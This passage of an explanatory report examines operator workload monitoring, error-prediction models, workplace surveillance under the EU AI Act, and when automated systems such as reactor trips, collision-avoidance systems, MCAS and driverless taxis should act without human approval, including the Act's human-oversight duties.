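Applying a workload model to a new task seems to be harder than applying it to a new person. Leva's group trained a neural network on EEG from a NASA test in which people juggle several cockpit-like tasks, such as tracking a target and managing fuel. According to her slides, it did not perform well on assembly work, but she gives no figures. Pušica, Mijović and colleagues (2025), in a systematic review that Leva co-wrote, found that workload is harder to estimate when people multitask, as they usually do in real jobs. Boring,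 Ridgeway and colleagues found that some signs of load in the brain are common to different tasks while others are specific to one task (*Continuous decoding of cognitive load from electroencephalography reveals task-general and task-specific correlates*).

For the tank, engineers would have to train a workload model on drills and routine work. The model would then have to recognise overload in an alarm flood, a different task and the one for which engineers have the least data.

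Amazu and colleagues chose logs because they don't require operators to wear the cap or the watch. They cite earlier work by Braarud and colleagues, who estimated the workload of control-room crews from speech, alarms and use of the controls. The best methods were right about 61% of the time, or 72% on average when trained on a single operator. Logs can show that an operator opened the tank display, but not whether they understood it.

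### Estimating the chance of an error

Engineers were quantifying human error long before they had such sensors. Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that a person will get a task wrong, so that a plant's risk calculations can include it alongside the probability that a valve sticks. SPAR-H, a widely used method from the American nuclear industry, starts with an error probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis and multiplies it by factors for the conditions. If the operator at the tank has barely enough time (a factor of 10) and is under high stress (a factor of 2), the estimate is 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2.

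An analyst uses expert judgement to make this estimate before or after a fault. It describes a typical operator in given conditions, whereas a monitoring system must assess a particular operator's current state.

Leva's group uses a model that includes the individual. Leva, Caimo and colleagues (2018), in *Task complexity, and operators' capabilities as predictor of human error*, link it to a formula that Rasch developed for educational tests:

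P(success) = e^(b − d) / (1 + e^(b − d))

Here b is the person's capability and d is the difficulty of the task, on the same scale. If the two are equal, the chance of success is 0.5. The gap between them does the rest:

| b − d | Chance of success | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

When b − d = 1, the formula gives 2.718 / 3.718, or about 0.73. Suppose tiredness lowers an operator's capability by one unit. Someone who started at b − d = 1 now fails half the time instead of 27% of the time. Someone who started at 4.6 still looks reliable, but their risk of failure has nearly tripled, from 1% to 2.7%.

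There is some evidence for both halves of the model. At a large manufacturer in Ireland, Leva and colleagues found that task complexity and workers' skills each helped to predict assembly errors, a result they called preliminary. Jang, Kim and Park (2021) found that operators in a Korean nuclear control room simulator committed more unsafe acts when the procedure scored higher on a standard measure of complexity. This second finding supports d but provides no evidence about b.

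Capability is the harder half to measure. *Revising the "Ability Corners" Approach* (Albarrán Morillo, Leva and Demichela, 2023) describes how researchers measured it on an assembly line. Workers guided an iron stick along a curved path without touching the sides, did simple actions with both hands at once, assembled small parts from instructions, and copied geometric patterns from memory. The tests took 10 to 12 minutes, and workers repeated them three times in a shift. These tests don't measure whether someone can work out why the pressure in a tank is falling. The paper proposes adding tests of reasoning, attention and judgement, and points out that the original tests did not account for experience, motivation or fatigue.

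A single formula also leaves out much of what happens during a fault. Comberti and Demichela (2019) modified the model in *Human performance in manufacturing tasks* because the outcome may not be a simple pass or fail. Difficulty changes from minute to minute and depends on what the operator has already done, since a wrong valve setting makes the next step harder. Colleagues can also catch a mistake. Rasch's method needs many people to attempt the same items, which is easy to arrange with exam questions but impossible with a fault that occurs once in ten years. The model is a reasonable way to think about matching people to routine tasks, but a poor basis for deciding during an upset that a particular operator is about to fail.

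### Predicting failure in the simulator

The CISC researchers tried to make that kind of prediction from the records of their control-room experiment. Abbas and colleagues used a hidden Markov model, which represents a process as moving between a few unobserved states, each of which tends to produce certain readings. Their model had three states and estimated the current one every second from plant readings, alarms and the participant's use of the controls. In the alarm flood, one state appeared only in the records of participants who failed. Abbas and colleagues report an accuracy of 95.8%.

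The accuracy of about 96% is less impressive than it sounds because the study had only 47 participants, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 86% to 99%. If Abbas and colleagues measured accuracy per second rather than per person, they had far more data points, but readings one second apart are nearly identical.

They also say that the model forecast failure "well in advance" but don't give a time, which is the number a plant would most need. The inputs included the state of the plant, so the "failure" state might have appeared only once the reactor was already getting too hot, when an ordinary temperature alarm would have worked as well. The usual way to recover hidden states from a finished recording also lets later readings influence the labels of earlier ones, so to test for early warning, researchers have to feed the model the data as it would have arrived.

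Leva's slides describe how her group used alarms from a British oil and gas facility to correctly predict, 15 seconds ahead, that the shutdown valves on a wellhead would trip. An automatic system could act in that time, but an operator could barely read the message and find the right display.

Amazu and colleagues took a different approach in 2025. They used 87 participants and all three scenarios, which gives 261 sessions, and trained a Bayesian network and a logistic regression to tell failures from successes. The network was right in 89.5% of cases and the regression in 86%. The models ranked their predictors as follows:

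| Rank | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of alarms | Scenario |
| 2 | Scenario | Number of alarms |
| 3 | Alarms acknowledged | Type of support |
| 4 | Displays opened | Response time |
| 5 | Response time | Displays opened |
| 6 | Type of support | |

The scenario is near the top of both lists, though it is not a fact about the operator. About 28% of sessions ended in failure, so a program that always predicted success would be right 72% of the time. Based on the network's estimates of success in each scenario, a rule that predicted failure in the alarm flood and success everywhere else would be right about 82% of the time, without using any information about the participant. Data on what people did during the session therefore improved accuracy by at most seven or eight percentage points.

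Even those points come partly from hindsight. Amazu and colleagues counted alarms and displays over the whole session, but an overheating reactor sets off more alarms, so a high count may result from failure. In the flood, "response time" meant how long the participant kept the reactor under control, which is nearly the same as the outcome. Someone who has seen six alarms by the fifth minute may have fifteen by the end, so a model trained on final totals would misclassify them at that point as having an easy time.

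The validation has a similar weakness. Amazu and colleagues randomly split the sessions into training and test sets 1,000 times and averaged the results. This keeps one lucky split from determining the result, but it adds no new people or faults. Each participant contributed three sessions, so unless the splits kept each person's sessions together, the same person's data could appear in both the training and test sets.

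Two details are still useful to anyone designing a monitor. The time to the first manual action did not help either model, although this was where AI advice had brought some of its clearest gains. And in the first version of the regression, people who opened more displays were less likely to fail. Amazu and colleagues had suggested that opening many displays could be a sign of poor awareness, so a monitor built on that assumption might have flagged the wrong people. (Participants who failed early may also have had less time to open displays.)

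A fairer test would train the models on two scenarios and try them on the third, using only the first five minutes of each session. Amazu and colleagues acknowledge that their models are static and plan to build versions that update as events unfold. Until someone runs such a test, the CISC data show only that failed sessions look different from successful ones afterwards, and not yet that the models can warn of failure early.

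### False alarms about a capable operator

In the simulator, the Bayesian network caught 78% of failures and wrongly flagged about 6% of successes. Failure was common there, and 84% of the warnings were right. Trained operators in a plant should fail far less often than students in a deliberately hard exercise. If they fail in one upset out of 100, then 1,000 upsets would include 10 failures and 990 successes. With the same error rates as in the simulator, the network would issue about 8 correct warnings and 58 false ones, so nearly nine in ten would be wrong.

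If the system took control at every warning, it would mostly interrupt good operators in the middle of a recovery. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the AI should take over only after the operator confirms. The operator could then dismiss a false alarm with a click and a moment's attention. But the operators who most need help are the least able to respond to a request for confirmation. An overloaded operator may miss it among the other alarms, or accept it without thinking.

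The system can rely on a less accurate estimate of the operator's state when its response is mild and easy to reverse. If it wrongly detects overload and hides low-priority alarms, the mistake does little harm because the operator can bring them back with one click. The same estimate can be far too unreliable to justify taking over a reactor.

### Surveillance, and data used against the worker

Workers have reasons to resist even an accurate monitor. Heart rate and sleepiness can be signs of illness, pregnancy or a bad night at home. Albarrán Morillo and colleagues report in their 2022 review that many proposed systems are hard to get accepted because they can also track what workers do.

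Fear of misuse is reasonable, because researchers in the field have proposed some of the uses that workers fear. The 2023 paper on ability tests discusses using them in hiring. It also proposes scoring workers by their errors at a workstation, and counts it as an advantage that they would not know anyone was evaluating them. The score is:

10 × (E − Emin) / (Emax − Emin)

E is the worker's number of errors, and Emin and Emax are the lowest and highest numbers among people at that workstation. The worker with the most errors always scores 10, however few they make. Three workers who make one, two and three errors in a shift score 0, 5 and 10, the same as three who make 10, 20 and 30. A manager who saw only the scores could discipline someone for making three errors.

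Secret scoring would also undermine safety. Operators who suspect the system is grading them may hide near misses or open displays they don't need to look attentive. Both would spoil the data.

Supporters of monitoring can reply that plants already watch their operators. Logs record every click, supervisors walk past, and investigators review the records after an accident. A monitor that detects fatigue before an accident at least gives operators something in return for being watched. Privacy is also not the only interest at stake, because an exhausted operator who fails can die or kill others.

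Better design can partly answer the objection. The 2022 review describes a system by Faramondi and colleagues in which workers hold their own sensor data. Control room staff learn only that something is abnormal and must ask the worker for a key to see the details. The system releases the key automatically only in certain health emergencies. This protects workers well on an ordinary day, but someone who refuses a manager's request for the key may still face consequences later.

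Abbas and colleagues suggest giving the AI's support to a supervisor instead of adding to the operator's load, but warn that this would mean disclosing the operator's state. The supervisor has the spare attention to act on a warning, but also writes the operator's appraisal. For the tank, a plant could send the supervisor a request for help without the reason, and delete the underlying data at the end of the shift unless there was an accident.

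### The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even if the worker consents. In its non-binding guidelines, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice, heartbeat or typing pattern.

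The ban does not cover fatigue. The Act's preamble distinguishes emotions such as anger, sadness and satisfaction from physical states such as pain and tiredness, and mentions systems that detect fatigue in pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. Stress is a more difficult case. The guidelines state that employers may not monitor stress levels generally in the name of health or safety, and that systems to detect burnout or depression at work remain prohibited. The safety exception is also narrow under the guidelines. It protects life and health, not property, and an employer has to show that the system is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would be enough.

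Applied to the control room, this gives roughly the following:

| System | Likely position under the ban |
|---|---|
| Camera that detects drowsiness | Outside it, because fatigue is not an emotion |
| Watches that track all operators' stress throughout the shift | Banned |
| Stress measurement during a dangerous operation, to prevent an accident | Allowed only if the employer can justify the safety exception |
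| EEG that estimates mental workload | Unclear, but probably outside it if the software infers no emotion |
| Program that predicts failure from alarms and clicks | Outside it, if it uses no biometric data and infers no emotion |

The same watch can therefore be lawful when used to detect tiredness and unlawful when used to detect anxiety. To rely on the safety exception for stress, a plant would also need evidence that the measurement prevents accidents and that its existing logs could not serve the same purpose. That would be hard to show with the research so far.

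Some of the field's earlier plans would now conflict with the ban. In their 2022 review, Albarrán Morillo and colleagues suggested adding emotions to the performance model, partly by using cameras to read facial expressions. They argued that boredom, anxiety and unhappiness lower performance. The ban's safety exception would not cover an EU factory that did this to raise output.

A system outside the ban is still subject to other rules. The Act classes AI as high-risk if it monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour or assigns them tasks based on personal traits. That could include a program that predicts an operator's failure from logs and one that uses ability tests to match workers to workstations. Data protection law also applies, and it treats health data as especially sensitive.

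## When should the machine act without the operator?

The operator at the tank has minutes to respond. Many hazards allow only a second or two, so a machine that needs a person's approval for every action would act too late to prevent an accident. Even with enough time, a person can make the outcome worse. In the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed, people working with an AI tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better at the task than they were. People who only monitor a machine also often miss the failures they are meant to catch. If a machine is already safer at a task, keeping a person in charge of it may lead to more deaths.

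### The time budget

A person can prevent harm only if:

detection + diagnosis + decision + action + system response < time to harm

System response is the time the equipment takes to have an effect after someone acts. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres per second) when a child runs into the road 30 metres ahead. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 13.4² / (2 × 7) = 12.8 metres to stop. It covers the other 17.2 metres in 1.3 seconds, so the brakes must take effect within that time.

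The times below are plausible assumptions, except for the transmission delays. Those are the quarter of a second each way that Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, reported for its overseas remote staff, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. (Those staff advise the cars and do not drive them.)

| Stage | Software in the car | Driver in the car | Driver at a remote desk |
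|---|---|---|---|
| Video reaches the driver | – | – | 0.25 s |
| Detection | 0.1 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Diagnosis and decision | 0.1 s | 0.6 s | 0.6 s |
| Moving a foot to the brake | – | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Command reaches the car | – | – | 0.25 s |
| Brakes bite | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Total | 0.3 s | 1.5 s | 2.0 s |
| Result | Stops 13 metres short | Hits the child at 14 mph | Hits the child at 26 mph |

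Better training could save the driver a few tenths of a second at most. Requiring the driver to approve braking would eliminate the software's speed advantage. But fast software helps only if it recognises the danger, and the Uber car in Tempe hit Elaine Herzberg even though it had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier.

### Safety trips

Process plants have long relied on automatic safety trips, which monitor a few measurements and shut equipment down when one of them crosses a limit. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. A trip cuts the current and the rods fall in within a few seconds, stopping the chain reaction. A power failure also releases the rods and shuts the reactor down.

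A trip shuts the system down when a measurement passes a set limit. No diagnosis is needed first, because shutting down is the right response to almost any fault that pushes the measurement past that limit.

Engineers usually give a trip its own sensors, since a faulty gauge shared with the ordinary controller could disable both. They often install three sensors and require two to agree before the trip acts. If each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a dangerous reading, the chance that at least two miss it is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, so two-out-of-three voting reduces both kinds of error more than 30-fold. This calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. Voting gives little protection when one cause disables several sensors at once, as ice probably did to the airspeed probes on Air France 447.

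The safety principles of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation call for automatic protection against faults that need a response within about 30 minutes. The tank fails in half that time, so by that nuclear standard the operator should not be its last defence.

Designers must also decide how easily an operator can cancel the automatic action. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost cooling water. A misleading instrument reading led the operators to believe the system was too full, so they throttled the pumps back, and about half the core melted.

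### A fighter jet that pulls up by itself

The US Air Force began installing an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in its F-16s in 2014. Fighter pilots can become so disoriented or absorbed in a target that they fly into the ground, or they can lose consciousness in a hard turn, in which case a warning can't help them.

The system continually predicts the path the jet would take if it began to recover now, and compares this with a digital map of the terrain. When the predicted path is about to touch a safety margin above the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g, and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the manoeuvre by holding a switch on the control stick.

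The timing matters because fighter pilots deliberately fly low and dive at the ground. If the system stepped in early, it would interrupt good flying and pilots would turn it off. The engineers ranked their requirements in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. They set the system to act only when about a second and a half or less remained before recovery became impossible. By then, a competent pilot who was aware of the ground would already be pulling up, so the system would interrupt very little intentional flying.

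In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn and his jet dived at supersonic speed. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, but the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it up before he regained consciousness. By mid-2019, Lockheed Martin, which makes the system, credited it with saving seven aircraft and eight pilots in seven such events. Nobody can be certain that all seven aircraft would otherwise have crashed, but the student's probably would have, because he was unconscious.

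The pilot's override is worth keeping here, because a pilot who can use it is at least awake. Drogoul and Palanque describe EASA's scheme as one in which AI could take non-overridable actions only as a safety tool for when the human is incapacitated.

### The 737 MAX: one sensor and four seconds

The Boeing 737 MAX had software that moved the controls without the pilots' command. It contributed to the crashes of two new airliners, one flown by Lion Air on 29 October 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines on 10 March 2019, which killed 346 people in total.

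The software, called MCAS, was meant to make the aircraft handle like older 737s when its nose was high. If a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights, the sensor in use gave a false reading soon after take-off.

MCAS could also act repeatedly. It moved the tail for up to about ten seconds. If the pilot reversed this with the trim switches, MCAS waited five seconds and, if the sensor still read high, moved the tail again. This happened more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. The captain kept countering it, then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

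Boeing had relied on the pilots as the backup. It assumed they would recognise the unwanted movement and respond within about four seconds, ultimately by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail. But its pilot manuals did not explain MCAS. In 2020, a US House committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator years earlier. US accident investigators found that Boeing's tests had left out the other warnings a faulty sensor would set off, such as false stall and airspeed alerts.

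The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the motor that moves the tail, as Boeing had advised after the first crash. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand wheel against the force of the air. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The US aviation regulator required new software before the aircraft could fly again. MCAS must now compare both sensors and stay off if they disagree. It may act only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it may never push the nose down further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the control column. These are sensible limits for any machine that acts unasked, but a designer who names a person as the backup still has to measure how quickly that person responds with all the alarms sounding.

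### Überlingen: two instructions at once

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations, with part of his warning system switched off for maintenance. He noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision.

Seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) instructed the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. TCAS units coordinate by radio so that they never send both aircraft the same way. The DHL pilots followed their TCAS instruction. The Russian pilots followed the controller, who did not know what TCAS had advised and repeated his instruction to descend. The two descending aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

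Either source of instructions alone would probably have separated the two aircraft. The German investigators found that the rules and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the two crews could reasonably reach different conclusions about which instruction took priority. Two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided in much the same way the year before.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets worldwide standards, then made the priority explicit. Pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it contradicts the controller, and a controller who learns of one must stop directing that aircraft until the conflict is over. TCAS has priority because, in the last half-minute, its data is more recent than the controller's and it accounts for the instruction given to the other aircraft. The controller keeps authority over everything else.

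### Driverless taxis against human drivers

Trips and collision-avoidance systems act briefly and then leave the work to people. Driverless taxis do all the driving on ordinary roads, so they are the most important test of removing the operator.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the best independent comparison so far of driverless cars with human drivers, though no journal has yet reviewed it. The three researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in four cities with nobody at the wheel. They had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

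The three researchers spent most of their effort making the two numbers comparable. Until the rules changed in June 2025, companies had to report even a scrape to the federal regulator, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 incidents involving several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. For the human baseline, they counted crashes in police records from the same urban areas and divided the total by official estimates of miles driven. They left out freeways, where the driverless cars did not yet go.

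That judgement is subjective, but only a large error would reverse the result. The researchers counted 64 of 372 driverless Waymo incidents. At the human rate, the count would have been about 203 (4.06 × 50), so they would have to have wrongly dismissed about 139 of the other 308 for the rates to be equal.

The results are less certain for individual cities and for deaths. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and about equal to the human rate in Austin, where Waymo had just two crashes. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one in 50 million miles, so this proves little.

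Waymo's own figures cover more driving. The latest peer-reviewed study, by Kusano and colleagues at the company (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports that the study found 92% fewer crashes injuring pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Over the 271.3 million miles driven by June 2026, Waymo calculates 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

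The size of such reductions depends heavily on the human baseline. For San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports. Dividing the IIHS figures by 0.68 to do the same gives:

| City | IIHS baseline | With unreported crashes added | Waymo's baseline | Waymo's cars |
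|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

This accounts for the whole difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles. Most of the gap remains in San Francisco, probably because Waymo weights its baseline towards the busy districts where its cars drive, while the IIHS figure covers the wider urban area. The weighting is reasonable, since dense streets are more dangerous. Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than its own baseline for the city but 64% fewer than the adjusted IIHS one, although the comparison is rough because the periods differ. The cars do better against both baselines, but the exact percentage is much less reliable than the direction.

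Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because nobody in them can be hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined federal reports from all the companies and found that about half of the driverless cars in crashes were empty. Someone was injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, 44% of those in which the driverless car had people in it, and 66% of comparable crashes involving human drivers. Empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between the driverless and human rates. This comparison covers only the severity of crashes, so it does not affect the IIHS finding that there were fewer of them.

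A further objection is that the average human driver is a weak benchmark, since the average includes drunk and distracted people in old cars. Insurance data partly address this. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than the general driving population. Compared with the newest human-driven cars, which have modern driver-assistance features, they had 86% and 90% fewer. This second result is the closest comparison here between a machine alone and a person and machine together, and the machine alone did much better. It still does not compare Waymo's cars with an alert, sober professional who has a similarly capable system as backup.

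None of this applies to driverless cars in general. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. Most of Waymo's competitors do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

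### The people behind the driverless car

Driverless taxis still have operators of a kind, who give remote assistance while the car keeps control. If a taxi stops at an unusual road closure, for instance, it can send a query to a person, who looks at the video and suggests a way round. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains the arrangement for Aurora's driverless trucks. The truck follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so, and if nobody answers, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

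In remote driving, a person steers and brakes from a desk, and a delay or lost connection can cause a crash. The Markey report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The companies' average one-way delays for remote assistance ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely, but only up to 10 miles an hour. At that speed, the remote driver in the worked example would stop within about 10 metres, compared with about 40 metres at 30 miles an hour. Waymo allows only its US-based incident team to move a car remotely, and only if the car has already stopped, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

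Waymo (2026) disclosed that, as of February 2026, about 70 of its remote staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per person, too many to watch at once, so the car must recognise when it needs help. Cheng and colleagues write that an autonomous ship's system can call the operator when it detects that it cannot cope, but the operator has to notice any failure the system does not detect. None of the seven companies that Markey questioned would disclose how often its staff intervene, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the safety record depends on them.

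The companies say that their cars would reject dangerous advice. Yet a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car wrong information, according to accident investigators cited in the Markey report. A car can easily reject advice to drive into an obstacle that its sensors detect, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer when it has requested help because it cannot interpret the scene.

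Many cars may also need help at the same moment. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some sent requests for confirmation, and these arrived faster than staff could answer them, as alarms do in an alarm flood. Cars stood still in the streets and Waymo suspended the service. If 700 cars send requests at once and each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 people need five minutes to answer them all. Flooding in Atlanta also led Waymo to suspend its service there, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

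Pulling over is not always safe. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misjudged the collision, so the taxi then pulled over as a precaution, dragging her about six metres. A human driver would very probably have known that she was under the car. Teoh and colleagues name this crash as one of two that were enough to shut down a company's driverless programme.

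Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Autonomy Teams*, doubt that remote staff can be confined to non-urgent situations, because real traffic may not leave time to assess the risk. That is a good reason to have the car brake before asking for help, and to leave people out of any decision that has to be made within a second or two.

### Which features favour which design?

Four features explain most of the differences between these cases:

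| Situation | Time to act | Operating conditions | Safe stop | Failures | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor outside its limits | Seconds | A few measured quantities | Yes, if cooling continues | Mostly foreseen | Automatic trip |
| Jet about to hit the ground | About 1.5 seconds | Mapped terrain, known aircraft | Level flight | Foreseen | Automatic, with an override |
| Two aircraft converging | Under a minute | Two aircraft, one manoeuvre | None needed, only separation | Foreseen | Crew follow the machine |
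| City taxi | Under a second to minutes | Mapped streets, selected cities | Usually | Mostly familiar, a few new | Machine drives, people advise |
| Airliner with several failed instruments | Seconds to minutes | Hard to list in advance | No | Often new combinations | Crew, with automatic support |

Available time is the first criterion because even a skilled operator may be unable to respond soon enough. If a realistic response would take too long, engineers must automate the action or slow the hazard down, for example with a larger tank or a lower speed limit.

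Engineers can test a machine on most of the situations it will face if the conditions it operates in are limited. Waymo can map a city and suspend its service during a flood. An airline can cancel a flight before take-off, but a crew already over the Atlantic has to deal with whatever weather it encounters.

Mistakes usually do less harm when a system can stop safely. A driverless taxi that stops needlessly blocks a street, but that is usually acceptable if it means the taxi doesn't have to interpret every strange scene. When a system can't stop safely, someone or something has to keep controlling it while working out what is wrong, so a capable operator matters more.

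New kinds of failure are the strongest reason to keep people. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and workers collected car batteries to power their instruments. They could not save the reactors, but no automatic system in the plant had been built to try such improvised measures. Neither people nor automation can handle a hazard that is new, moves too fast for people, and leaves no safe way to stop. Bainbridge's advice not to build a plant with such a hazard still applies.

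The operator and the machine can both protect the tank. Engineers could set a trip, with its own three pressure sensors, to stop the pump shortly before the tank would fail, at the pressure it would reach about 13 minutes into the nitrogen fault. Until then, the operator can look for the cause and switch to the backup, which keeps the plant running. If the operator fails, the plant loses some production but the trip saves the tank. The trip would also work for an unforeseen cause, if the pressure fell slowly enough and stopping the pump was still the right response.

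## What do regulators require of the operator, and who answers for a failure?

A plant that protects its tank with an automatic trip still needs an operator to find the fault before the trip stops production. Regulators can require that operator's presence, ability or demonstrated performance. Presence means only that somebody is at the desk. Ability means that the person also has the training, information and controls to step in. Demonstrated performance means that tests have shown that people in this job catch the machine's errors. An operator who accepts every diagnosis without reading it can satisfy a rule about presence or ability, but not one about performance.

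### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets its most detailed duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 covers human oversight of these systems, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording. The provider, the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

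The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| Point | What the person must be able to do | An example at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the program has no data on stuck valves, and notice when its readings freeze |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that "no fault found" may be wrong |
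| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that about three in ten diagnoses marked 70% are wrong |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Reject the diagnosis of a valve fault and switch back from the backup |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Take over the nitrogen valve without a sudden change in flow |

All five points describe abilities. The provider must make it possible for an operator to notice a wrong diagnosis, but Article 14 does not specify what share of wrong diagnoses operators must catch. Article 15 does require the provider to declare the AI's accuracy. A manual for the diagnostic program could therefore give the program's score of 85 out of 100 but no figure for how accurate the operator and the program are together.

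A regulator could read the word "effectively" as a demand for results, but would then need a way to measure them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists, which are simple but may be passed by oversight that doesn't work, with user experiments, which cost much more and depend on the setting. At the tank, an inspector with a checklist would confirm that there is an override button, while an experimenter would feed the program a false valve position and count how many operators pressed the button.

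Point (b) is the weakest of the five because it requires only awareness. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment confirmed that a deferral gave no information about the patient, yet it still seems to have reassured many of them. A provider could arguably comply with point (b) by adding a slide to a training course. But the point applies "in particular" to systems that provide information or recommendations, so a provider cannot claim that a program needs no safeguards because a person makes the final decision.

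Point (e) assumes that a safe state exists. An airliner in flight has no safe state to stop in, and the Cruise taxi in San Francisco injured a woman further when it pulled over to reach one. A program that only gives advice is easy to stop, but the operator then has to diagnose the fault alone, starting partway through it.

Article 14 requires a second person only when a remote biometric system identifies someone. Two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. The article has no such rule for control rooms, where a second check would often take too long.

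### The employer's side

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Before introducing a high-risk system, employers must tell workers and their representatives.

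The rule requires an employer to name a person who is formally qualified and has the authority to act. It does not explicitly require that this person have enough time for the task. A trained operator with full authority may be watching four units at once, and a regulator could object only by relying on the vague word "support".

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act place duties on companies, and a company that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act uses "operator" for companies such as providers and deployers, not for the person operating the system. It does not cover who is to blame after an accident, which remains a matter for criminal law and the rules on compensation.

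### Which control rooms does the Act cover?

The tank's program would probably not be high-risk. Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Chemical plants are not on the list. The program could still be high-risk if it were a safety component of certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment. Otherwise, the formaldehyde plant could install it without meeting Article 14.

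Even in the listed sectors, much depends on what counts as a safety component. The EU narrowed the definition in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). According to its preamble, a system does not fulfil a safety function if its sole purpose is to assist users, optimise performance or automate something for convenience. A European Parliament summary adds the condition that a failure of the system must not put health or safety at risk.

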